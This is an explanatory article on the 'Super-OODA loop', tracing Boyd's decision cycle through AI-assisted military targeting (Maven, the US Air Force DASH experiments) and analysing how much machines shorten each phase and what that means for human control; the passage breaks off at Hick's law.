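# The Super-OODA Loop: Machine-Speed Decision Cycles and Human Control

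## Boyd's decision cycle and the Super-OODA loop

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people make decisions in a conflict. John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, developed it from the 1970s onward. Soldiers, business consultants and sports coaches have since borrowed it, usually for the single lesson that whoever gets through the cycle faster tends to win. The Super-OODA loop is a recent extension of the model. Michael Raska, who studies military innovation at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, uses the name for a cycle in which artificial intelligence performs or directs all four phases at machine speed, while people mostly set the terms on which it runs.

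### The loop in a dogfight

Boyd's best-known illustration was the air war over Korea, where American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, by Stephen Robinson, describes Boyd's comparison of the two aircraft. The MiG climbed, accelerated and sustained turns better, but the Sabre had a bubble canopy, which gave its pilot a better view, and hydraulic flight controls, which Boyd likened to power steering in a car.

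Suppose a Sabre pilot has a MiG behind him. He observes it through the canopy. He orients by using the MiG's speed and angle, along with his training and earlier fights, to work out that its pilot is closing too fast to follow a tight turn. He decides to turn hard and then reverse. He acts, and the hydraulic controls convert his hand movement into a change of direction with little delay. The MiG overshoots. Its pilot now has to start again from observation because his picture of the fight is out of date, and by the time he has a new one, the Sabre has changed direction again.

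Boyd (2018) called abrupt changes of this kind fast transients in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the posthumous edition of his briefing slides. He advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's loop. Getting inside means changing the situation faster than the opponent can make sense of it, so that the opponent is always responding to a situation that has already passed. Robinson quotes the historian Martin van Creveld, who compares the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two that his opponent makes.

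Boyd cared a great deal about what this does to the opponent's mind. An opponent who cannot form a mental picture that fits events becomes confused, and starts to over-react to some things and under-react to others. Boyd wanted to cause this confusion by compressing your own time and stretching out the adversary's at once. His recipe for air combat therefore pairs quick, clear sensors with suppressed or distorted signatures, which make your own aircraft hard to detect or easy to misread. This concealment and deception make up half of the recipe, and they work by slowing the adversary rather than by speeding up your own side.

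The Korean example is weaker evidence than it once seemed. Boyd believed that Sabres had shot down about eleven MiGs for every loss, which seemed to need a special explanation because the aircraft were roughly equal. Robinson repeated the usual figure of 10 to 1 in a 2021 book but has since withdrawn it. Among the later estimates he collects, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson put the ratio at about 5.8 to 1 overall, with 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions and about 9 to 1 against all other MiG units. Thomas McKelvey Cleaver puts the overall ratio between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1. Some MiGs were also lost for reasons unrelated to decision cycles. The aircraft could flip into a spin at very high speed, and American pilots ambushed many others during take-off and landing.

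Sabre pilots had the same advantages in canopy and controls against the elite divisions, so the gap between 1.4 and 9 was probably due mainly to the opposing pilots. This is consistent with Boyd's model, since he counted training and experience as part of orientation, but it means that the most popular proof that a shorter cycle wins by itself no longer holds. Boyd told a critic in the early 1980s that the idea had come from anomalies in the development and flight tests of two later prototypes, the YF-16 and YF-17, and not from Korea.

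### Orientation and the diagram of 1995

Boyd preferred talking to publishing, and he constantly revised his briefings. Grant Hammond, who edited the *Discourse*, has seen 19 versions of it. Boyd also revised the loop. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, from Slightly East of New, a blog devoted to Boyd's ideas, he was using the phrase by the mid-1970s and still described four steps in a straight line in 1989. The fuller version appeared in a sketch of 28 June 1995, in a short briefing called *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. Orientation sits at the centre of that sketch, with the other phases arranged around it, according to the same blog's *The OODA Loop and Lean*.

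A printing error cut off part of the diagram in the 2018 edition of the briefings, and Air University's *Errata* supplies it whole. Reading from the left, observation takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the results of earlier actions. These feed forward into orientation, where Boyd drew five elements that act on each other:

- cultural traditions
- genetic heritage
- previous experiences
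- new information
- analysis and synthesis, which for Boyd meant taking existing ideas apart and building new ones from the pieces

Orientation feeds decision, which Boyd also labelled "hypothesis", and decision feeds action, which he also labelled "test". So an action tests the decision-maker's understanding of the situation, and its results feed back into observation.

Boyd's diagram also has lines for what he called "implicit guidance and control", which matter for automation. They run from orientation directly to observation and directly to action. The line to observation means that what people already believe governs where they look. The line to action means that people can skip the explicit decision. An experienced pilot who sees a familiar threat starts turning without listing his options. Humans therefore already have a fast path through the loop, which they develop through years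 of training. A machine that reacts in milliseconds also relies on an orientation that somebody prepared in advance. Humans and machines differ in what went into that preparation and in whether they can detect that it no longer fits.

Orientation also explains how the slower side can be ahead. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest between A and B in which B acts fast but in the wrong direction, which helps A. A holds the initiative even though B's loops are inherently faster. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, written for the NATO-linked air-power centre JAPCC, Owen Daniels raised a related worry about military AI, that talk of OODA loops can over-emphasise speed at the expense of decision quality.

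Robinson judges that the 1995 version has had little influence, unlike the earlier four-step cycle. Boyd's thinking as a whole did reach doctrine. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces it through the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and the Marine Corps' warfighting manual of 1989 to the "network-centric warfare" of the mid-1990s, whose advocates wanted to connect sensors, headquarters and precision weapons to speed up decision cycles. In this history, AI is the next means of speeding them up.

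### Raska's three stages

Raska has set out the Super-OODA loop in at least three places. The term appears in the full title of his 2024 article *Reshaping Air Power Doctrines*, published in DIACC's *Selected Papers*, a collection on air power from the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025 he wrote a short commentary for his own school, RSIS, titled *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* The longest treatment is his April 2025 policy note on mitigating risks, written for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023. The note includes a table, adapted from the 2024 article, that traces each phase through past, present and future stages. A condensed version follows.

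| Phase | Past: human-driven | Present: technology-augmented | Future: AI-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | What a pilot or operator can see, plus basic sensors | Live inputs from satellites, drones, radar and electronic-warfare systems | Predictive sensing across cyber, space and physical domains, with computing close to the sensor |
| Orient | One person's awareness, training and experience | AI helps to fuse many sources and recognise patterns | Learning systems continuously update their models of the situation and the adversary |
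| Decide | Intuition, doctrine and rules of engagement | Decision aids and simulations; partial automation where time is short | Autonomous, decentralised decisions with limited human oversight |
| Act | Manual, at the pace of human reactions and the chain of command | Fast, semi-automated systems such as missile defence | Machine-to-machine execution under rules of engagement fixed beforehand |

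The human-driven stage covers Korea and Vietnam. Pilots relied on their eyes, early-warning radar and limited radio, and better equipment did not always help. The Sparrow air-to-air missile, for example, succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time in Vietnam. The American services responded by giving crews realistic practice before combat, the Navy through its Top Gun school, set up in 1969, and the Air Force through its Red Flag exercises, which began in 1975. In Boyd's terms, they were trying to improve orientation, since they could do little about reaction times.

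Raska dates the technology-augmented stage from the 2010s. His examples include Ukrainian drones that detect and locate enemy positions by themselves, and a command system in Singapore whose software matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. He also quotes an unnamed defence expert he interviewed in 2023, who said that analysts point their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and choose what to analyse according to what they already believe they need to know. Boyd's cycle includes the same feedback from orientation to observation. Adding sensors does not remove this circularity, because someone or something still has to choose where to point them.

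The AI-driven stage is the Super-OODA loop itself, which Raska expects over the next two decades. He expects squadrons of uncrewed combat aircraft to coordinate with people and with each other, and fire-control systems and drone swarms to carry out decisions in milliseconds. Decision and action become hard to separate, while people still define the mission's parameters or provide strategic oversight.

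His formal definition is looser than the table suggests. He describes the loop as a fusion of AI-enabled sensing and reasoning with "semi-autonomous or autonomous strike mechanisms" that increasingly direct the last two phases. "Semi-autonomous" leaves room for a person somewhere in the cycle, and "increasingly" makes the machines' control a matter of degree. The term therefore covers systems in which a person keeps some part in the strike, systems in which nobody takes part once they are running, and those in between. Arguments about it go wrong when people mean different systems without saying so.

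The largest conceptual change is in the orient row. Raska writes that orientation will become computational as well as cognitive, and that self-learning systems will carry it out. In a trained model, data takes the place of the culture, heritage and personal experience that Boyd included in orientation. Raska cites the scholar James Johnson's warning that automating the loop may push aside its most vital function. He also worries about what he calls the "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of uneven reliability each reinterpret events and the people relying on them lose track of what is happening.

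Raska attaches two caveats to the term that are worth keeping. He writes that the prefix "super" marks a change in the scale, tempo and reach of decision-making, and implies neither superiority nor approval. He also writes that the concept "remains largely academic and theoretical", though he says early versions are already visible in some surveillance networks, command posts and decision-support systems (software that analyses data or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person). The concept can be largely theoretical while early versions exist if those versions are parts of a loop. Neither the commentary nor the note gives a measured time from observation to responding action for any complete loop.

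Raska's RSIS commentary, published three months earlier in January, lacks these caveats. It asks whether AI could be the key to "decision dominance" and credits the loop with "unparalleled speed and precision". It raises risks such as misidentified civilians, hacked systems and unclear accountability, but late and mostly as questions. The April note reuses some of the same passages with small changes that alter their emphasis. The commentary says uncrewed aircraft would manoeuvre faster than adversaries could respond, and the note adds "ideally". The commentary also says the loops would minimise "human reliance" in split-second decisions, which presumably means reliance on humans. The note replaces this phrase with "human control". It gives far more room to brittle systems, deceptive data and escalation, and closes with recommendations on training, accountability, security and international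 norms. Raska's forecast hardly changed, but he was less willing in April to present it as good news.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort automated systems by what a person can do while the system operates. Their labels use the word "loop" and describe authority over particular actions.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. Singapore's command software fits this description if it proposes a strike and an officer must accept it before anyone fires. According to *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, AI can reduce the time needed for observation and orientation to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person has to make the decision.

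With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An example is a missile-defence battery set to engage incoming missiles automatically, with a crew at the console who can call off an engagement. The crew is on the loop in practice only if it has enough time to see a mistake and intervene before the engagement ends.

With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop individual actions while the system runs. The RSIS commentary describes a future case in which AI intercepts hypersonic missiles under pre-set protocols, without the usual human oversight. People would still decide the conditions under which the machine acts without further approval, but they would do so in advance, when they wrote the protocols and switched the system on. This is usually called pre-authorisation.

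A Super-OODA loop in Raska's sense normally has people on the loop or out of it. He expects human-in-the-loop arrangements to increasingly give way to chains of machines that communicate with each other. A system that prepares a target list in seconds and then waits ten minutes for an officer has compressed two phases but still belongs to the technology-augmented stage.

### Neighbouring terms

Several other phrases circulate in the same debate, and writers often use them as if they were interchangeable.

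John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, used the term "hyperwar" in 2017 for a kind of war in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop. Hyperwar therefore describes the character of a conflict, whereas a Super-OODA loop is something that one armed force could build and use in an otherwise slow war. Raska also leaves more decisions to people than Allen and Husain do, at least about mission limits and strategy.

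The "battlefield singularity" is the point at which combat moves too fast for human cognition to keep up. The term comes from Chinese military writers, and Elsa Kania, an American analyst of China's armed forces, brought it to English-speaking readers in a report of the same year. A force might build Super-OODA loops because it expects this point to arrive, or might help bring it about by building them. Someone can doubt that a whole battlefield will ever reach that point and still accept that machines will close the loop in missile defence.

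"Decision advantage" describes a result, whatever means a force uses to achieve it. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, note that military thinkers have historically tied advantage to observing, orienting, deciding and acting more skilfully and more rapidly than an adversary. Because skill matters as well as speed, a force can gain decision advantage without AI, through better intelligence, a good deception plan or well-trained junior officers. A force with a Super-OODA loop can still lack it if its machines quickly reach the wrong conclusion.

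The model closest to Raska's idea is "Predict-Act", which White (2026) describes in *Untying the OODA Loop* for the US Army War College. An algorithm forecasts an event and triggers a response once its confidence passes a set threshold, so the process becomes a linear sequence instead of a loop. Raska keeps all four phases and gives them to machines, whereas White thinks the orient and decide phases more or less disappear, which makes the choice of threshold the last real human decision.

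### The claims in dispute

Most of the argument over Super-OODA loops concerns three claims, and Raska's own texts contain a version of each.

Raska says in both the commentary and the note, in nearly those words, that the loop runs beyond human cognitive limits. This could mean that a person is too slow to react, has too much data to read, or cannot follow the machine's reasoning even with unlimited time. A system can exceed one of these limits without exceeding the others.

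Another is that machine speed makes human control meaningless. Raska warns that operators in very fast engagements may be unable to check the sources, logic or implications of a machine's decisions. They could still have the formal power to stop the machine. The dispute is over whether that power, or limits a commander set hours or months earlier, gives people enough control to direct the use of force and answer for it.

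The remaining claim is that automated forces may escalate crises too fast for anyone to stop. Raska writes that as machines displace human deliberation, there is less room for reflection, proportionality and escalation control. White fears runaway crises when opposing algorithms react to each other, an outcome other writers call a flash war. The design of a single loop determines less here than it does for the other two claims, because the danger White describes also depends on what the opponent has built and how it responds.

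## How AI shortens each phase of the cycle

All three claims depend on how much time machines save and where in the cycle they save it. The savings are very uneven. Most published figures describe one step within one phase, so a tool that writes a plan in eight seconds does not shorten the whole OODA loop to eight seconds.

### Observing and orienting

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen describe drones that filmed around the clock while nobody reviewed the footage in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They have no precise military figures, so they cite a civilian estimate from 2022, when the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its imagery.

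Machines shorten observation in two ways. Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors, so that a radar echo, a heat signature and a radio signal from the same vehicle appear as one object instead of three. White describes how the F-35 fighter's software does this in flight, merging radar, cameras and data from other units into one picture on the pilot's visor. Onboard processing puts the computer next to the sensor. A drone that recognises vehicles by itself can send a label and a position over its radio link instead of all its video.

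Both techniques are in service. Raska cites Ukrainian reconnaissance drones, modified by local firms such as Infozahyst, that can locate enemy positions even where GPS does not work. The "predictive sensing" in his future column is still a projection.

Orientation takes longer because somebody has to work out what an object is and whether it matters. Classification software gives each object a label and a confidence score. Ranking software then sorts the objects by type, heading or distance from friendly troops, so an officer sees a missile launcher before a parked lorry.

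The American military's main tool for this is Maven Smart System, a map-based program that the data company Palantir built for Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative that began in 2017. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts confirm or correct the label. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to figures from the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS repeats. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, lists fusion, identification, tracking and plan generation as separate tools within the platform; no single algorithm turns raw data into an approved target.

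Tech Brew, a trade newsletter, reports that in US military tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time as of 2024, against about 84 per cent for human analysts. At 60 per cent, four labels in ten need correcting, so analysts spend part of the time the software saves on checking its labels. CSIS says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no newer accuracy figure.

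Large language models now extend Maven's role in orientation. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that handles imagery intelligence, told Manson that these models can process thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. Interpreting intent is much closer to what Boyd meant by orientation than detecting a truck in an image is. It is also harder to check, because an analyst cannot verify an interpretation by looking at the image again.

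### Deciding and acting

A machine can shorten a decision by preparing it for a person or by making it in the person's place. Maven prepares decisions. Once a user has picked a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares their time to strike, distance and fuel. Maven's weapon-matching software is in service, but software that writes whole battle plans, including escorts, refuelling and jamming, was still on trial in the American experiments described below.

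A machine replaces the human decision when it acts on a threshold. Suppose a system predicts that an incoming object will hit a ship and gives the prediction a score between 0 and 1. If someone has set the threshold at 0.95, the system fires at 0.96 and holds fire at 0.94, without anyone making a choice at that moment. Armed forces already use such triggers in automatic ship and missile defence, but using them to select and launch a general battle plan is a projection.

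Software can also speed up the act phase. Machine-to-machine tasking sends an order as data directly from the planning software to the unit or weapon that will carry it out. Maven does some of this by letting a user order a strike and watch its effects from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Chains in which machines task each other without human input belong mostly to Raska's future stage.

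Terminal guidance takes over the last stretch of an attack. Ukraine mass-produces small first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming can cut the link as the drone approaches. With onboard guidance, the drone predicts where the target is moving and finishes the attack by itself. White treats these drones as an example, already in use, of a machine completing the cycle, but he gives no hit rates or reaction times.

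A pilot with a working link can already steer a drone into a slow vehicle, so onboard guidance matters here because it lets the attack continue when the link fails. The gain has less to do with speed than White's account suggests. If the pilot chose the target before losing contact, the drone has taken over the act phase but not the decision. If the drone can also switch to another target, it has taken over part of the decision too. Both cases would look like an autonomous attack to an outside observer.

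### Adding up the cycle

The cycle time is the sum of the times that the four phases take:

T = t(observe) + t(orient) + t(decide) + t(act)

In an invented example, a drone unit is hunting for a rocket launcher. Finding the launcher in the video takes 600 seconds, and identifying it and checking it against other reports takes 900. The commander needs 240 seconds to decide. Passing on the order and firing takes another 60, not counting the weapon's flight time. The total is 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes.

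Now suppose that software makes every phase except the decision a hundred times faster.

| Phase | People only | AI in three phases | AI in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 600 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Orient | 900 s | 9 s | 9 s |
| Decide | 240 s | 240 s | 2.4 s |
| Act | 60 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Total | 1,800 s | 255.6 s | 18 s |
| Overall gain | – | about 7 times | 100 times |

Making three phases a hundred times faster makes the whole cycle only seven times faster, because the commander's four minutes, which used to be 13 per cent of the cycle, are now 94 per cent of it. Better software can add little more. Even if the other three phases took no time, the cycle would still last 240 seconds and would be only 7.5 times faster than the original. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which states that the part of a process left unchanged limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

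Speeding up the cycle therefore creates pressure to shorten the human step, even when nobody set out to remove it. In the middle column, doubling the speed of the software again would save less than eight seconds, while asking the commander to decide in two minutes instead of four would save 120. The full hundredfold gain would require a decision in 2.4 seconds, which is too short for anyone to weigh a strike, so in practice either a machine decides or a person has decided beforehand.

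The sum assumes that each phase waits for the one before, but an experienced crew starts to decide while it is still looking, and this overlap shortens the whole cycle. The sum also doesn't show whether the extra speed is useful. If the launcher needs ten minutes to pack up and leave, a 30-minute cycle is too slow and a four-minute cycle is fast enough. Cutting the cycle to 18 seconds would then gain nothing and lose the commander's judgement.

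### What the US Air Force measured

The best-documented tests are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), held in Las Vegas in 2025. In each sprint, programmers from several companies and one military team wrote software for a single step in managing an air battle, and the Air Force compared the results with those of battle managers working without it. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, linked three steps. The Air Force ran all of these experiments and reported the results itself, and its 711th Human Performance Wing helped assess them.

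| Experiment | Step | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Working out which actions are possible and permissible against an object | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Three times as many valid solutions; error rate "on par" with people |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds for recommendations | Accuracy "on par" with people; 70 per cent valid in one case |
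| DASH 3, September 2025 | Writing plans with routes, fuel and supporting forces | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | 97 per cent of plans usable for the best tool, against 48 per cent for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one officer | No figures released at the time |

In DASH 1, battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, and then through similar scenarios with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, gives the results as an initial analysis by Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project. The order matters. Everyone had already had one round of practice before the software arrived, and practice alone makes people faster. It probably does not explain a sevenfold gain, but it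 may explain some of it. (The match with the sevenfold gain in the worked example is a coincidence.)

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software in DASH 2 was as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude was more reserved in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather.

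Both accounts can be true if people also made many errors. Even a comparable error rate becomes a bigger problem as the number of plans grows. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, as in the case the department mentions, someone would have to identify about 90 invalid solutions for each problem.

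Checking uses up much of the time the software saves. By the general's figures, the software produces a plan every 0.8 seconds and the staff produces one every 5.3 minutes, a 400-fold difference. If an officer needs a minute to check a machine plan for subtle errors, each one takes about a minute in total, and the advantage falls to about fivefold. This is the same situation as in the middle column of the earlier table, with checking as the slow human step.

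DASH 3 had the most impressive results because the software was better as well as faster. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, attributes the 97 per cent to the best of the tools and gives no average for the rest. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent. Going from 19 minutes to under one minute cuts the time by about 95 per cent, but Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the project, claimed only "up to 90% faster". He may have been comparing different tasks.

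Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but at least one junior airman had no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages beforehand, and the people often forgot or misremembered details that the best software retained. The 48 per cent therefore probably understates how well a practised staff would do on a familiar problem, although a real war would also bring unfamiliar ones.

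The "under one minute" figure excludes the work that the winning tool's developers did beforehand. They cleaned up all the data by hand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. Human operators also had to supply weather effects such as airfield closures by hand, because the simulation could not fully model them. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is only one of 13 steps in his team's model for producing an executable plan.

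MASH came closer to testing a chain of steps. One tool proposed what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons for it, and a third added the supporting forces, while a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. The speed figure comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who told Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six. The team had also had a week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund offered only "initial trends" because the analysis was still under way. A further sprint ended in September 2026, but *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives no speed or accuracy results for it.

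Together, the experiments are good evidence that software can produce options much faster than people can, and DASH 3 suggests that well-prepared software can sometimes produce better ones. The experiments did not time a complete cycle from sensor detection to weapon response.

### Maven in exercises and in war

Maven, by contrast, has been used in real operations, but the public figures for it are mostly numbers of people or targets rather than times in seconds.

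The most cited result comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history. It had more than 2,000 people, while the corps used about 20. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, repeats the comparison and traces it to a 2024 report by CSET's Emelia Probasco. The result is a hundredfold saving in staff at about the same level of performance, not a hundredfold gain in speed. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, and computing and communications improved in other ways during the two decades between them.

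The saving in staff is plausible if Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, is right that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. He gave those figures in March 2026. If they are literally true, software that gathered the data instantly would let the same people do about 33 times as much analysis.

CSIS's speed figures come from an unnamed official whom Manson interviewed. The official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. CSIS does not give the baseline, task or method behind these figures, and it is unclear whether the two gains multiply. The figures are therefore little better as evidence than a statement that users found the system much faster.

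Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 by 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO's own version reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 (NATO, 2026).

The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, was the largest test so far. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026). That is an average of roughly 300 a day, well below the first day's count.

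CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the campaign as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. These claims are unlikely to both be right if they refer to the same quantity. A count of targets is also a poor measure of cycle time, because it depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and because planners can prepare a first day's list weeks ahead.

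Defense One (2026) describes the planning process that Maven speeds up. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places that forces may not strike, such as schools. Specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for the air units. Software helps most with the database and the weapon matching because those steps are largely searching and comparing.

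Cooper said in March 2026 that AI tools turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", while people always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not say which processes he meant or, according to DefenseScoop, name the tools. His description fits the middle column of the worked example, in which machines do the preparation in seconds and people keep the last step. A guest commentary for RUSI contrasts this campaign with an American operation nine months earlier and argues that the central question of command is becoming when human judgement takes place. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many observers fear the speed leaves too little room for human oversight. Whether it does depends on how people review the lists in practice.

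### White's path to "predict-act"

White describes what happens if the compression continues until the decision goes too. He divides the change into three stages.

In the first, observation and orientation merge into "recognition", and the cycle becomes recognise, decide, act. White's examples include the F-35's fused display and Maven. A commander gets a finished picture instead of assembling one from separate reports. White compares this with the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that experienced leaders match a situation to a familiar pattern rather than comparing lists of options.

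In the second stage, "anticipation" replaces recognition, and the system forecasts what may happen next so that a force can prepare before the enemy moves. White's examples include systems that use past movements, supply routes and terrain to predict, days in advance, where an enemy will set up defences, and Ukrainian drone swarms that reassign roles among themselves in anticipation of jamming.

White also includes the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew under AI control against human pilots in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He says these flights demonstrate that machine learning can position an aircraft by anticipating a human pilot's manoeuvres. Because they were real flights, they are stronger evidence than a simulation would be. But White reports no reaction times or win rates, and from outside the cockpit, anticipating a turn can be hard to distinguish from reacting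 to it very quickly. The X-62A is an experimental aircraft, so its flights belong with the trials rather than the fielded systems.

In the third stage, anticipation and decision merge into "prediction", leaving only two steps, predict and act. Boyd's pilot gained his advantage by responding to events faster than his opponent did, whereas a predict-act system tries to gain it by acting before the event happens. Cycle time is no longer a good measure of such a system because it starts at an observation, and the system can act before there is an event to observe.

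White argues that this stage is already here in limited systems, citing automatic air defence and the Ukrainian drones, but these examples give his argument less support than he suggests. An air-defence computer extrapolates the path of a missile in flight a few seconds ahead, and a guided drone does the same with a moving vehicle. White's warnings, however, concern machines that predict what an enemy intends to do and strike first, which none of his fielded examples does. Predicting intent is much harder than extrapolating a path, and there is far less data to learn from. The closest examples he gives are planning tools that attach confidence levels to suggested courses of action, and there he describes only a movement towards pre-authorisation.

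A reader's reply on the same page challenges the first stage. The reader argues that a fused picture is better observation and may bypass orientation without speeding it up. In the reader's account of Klein, expert recognition also involves noticing what is missing, imagining how a plan might fail and explaining why things are happening. Software that classifies objects does only part of this. The objection seems right for systems that only label and locate objects, so some of the time saved in orientation may come from skipping part of the work.

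### Delays that remain

Software does not remove the many military delays that have little to do with thinking, such as travel time. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs over an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, however quickly someone ordered the launch. A convoy averaging 50 kilometres an hour takes six hours to drive 300 kilometres.

Supply works the same way. CSET studied how AI could help to resupply Army artillery and rocket units with ammunition, and concluded that the process could be faster and need fewer people. The software would handle information, such as which units are running short and what is available where, but people would still have to load the lorries and manufacture the shells. CSET also found that getting the data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because much of it sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, where no tool can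 reach it. The developers who did so well in DASH 3 had solved a small version of this problem by hand.

Some delays come from routine and may be easier to shorten. American air forces plan each day's flights through a 72-hour cycle, and CSET thinks AI gives them a chance to revisit this decades-old timeline. No one has yet shown how much AI could shorten the cycle.

Consultation is slow because several people have to agree. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace, and can only prepare options for a general who does. Software can give the general better options sooner, but the general still has to approve the plan. Allied governments face the same limit. Maven includes a tool that speeds up the paperwork for sharing intelligence with partners, which may help them see the same evidence earlier, but they still have to decide whether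 to go to war over it.

Suppose the weapon in the worked example needs 20 minutes to reach the launcher. The original cycle then lasts 50 minutes. With AI in every phase except the decision, it lasts about 24 minutes, and handing the decision to a machine as well shortens it only to about 20. The commander's four minutes are a sixth of the 24-minute total, whereas without the flight time they would be nearly all of it. The pressure to remove the human decision is therefore greatest where weapons arrive within seconds, as in missile defence, and much weaker in a long-range strike, where a few minutes of thought add relatively little to the total time.

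## What "beyond human cognitive limits" means

The commander in the worked example took four minutes to decide. That was slow beside the software, but four minutes of thought is well within anyone's abilities. Raska's phrase "beyond human cognitive limits" covers delays like this one as well as tasks that no person could ever perform in time. The RSIS commentary attaches it to split-second decisions, which makes it sound like a claim about reflexes. Raska uses it more broadly in the April note, and the phrase runs together four claims:

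- A machine acts faster than a person can react.
- It handles more information than a person can take in.
- A person cannot follow its reasoning in the time available.
- Its speed leaves people no time to deliberate or consult each other.

A shortage of time and difficulty understanding a model's output call for different remedies. A longer-range radar gives a headquarters more time to confer, but it does not make the output easier to understand.

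### Reaction time

Psychologists measure simple reaction time by giving people one signal and one possible response. Woods, Wyma and colleagues tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen (*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, 2015). Participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted screen and mouse delays. Reaction time increased by only about half a millisecond per year of age.

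Adding a choice more than doubled the reaction time. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice reaction time task*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,466 people from the same pool of volunteers press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. They took 550 milliseconds on average. They needed 527 milliseconds to reject the orange F, which shares neither feature with the target, and 577 to reject the blue F, which shares its colour. They also made about twice as many mistakes with letters that resembled the target. A radar operator who has to tell a missile from an aircraft on a similar course is probably also slower and makes more mistakes.

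More options slow people down further. Hick's law, named after the psychologist William Hick, describes the average reaction time T. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives the version in more recent use:

T = T₀ + a log N

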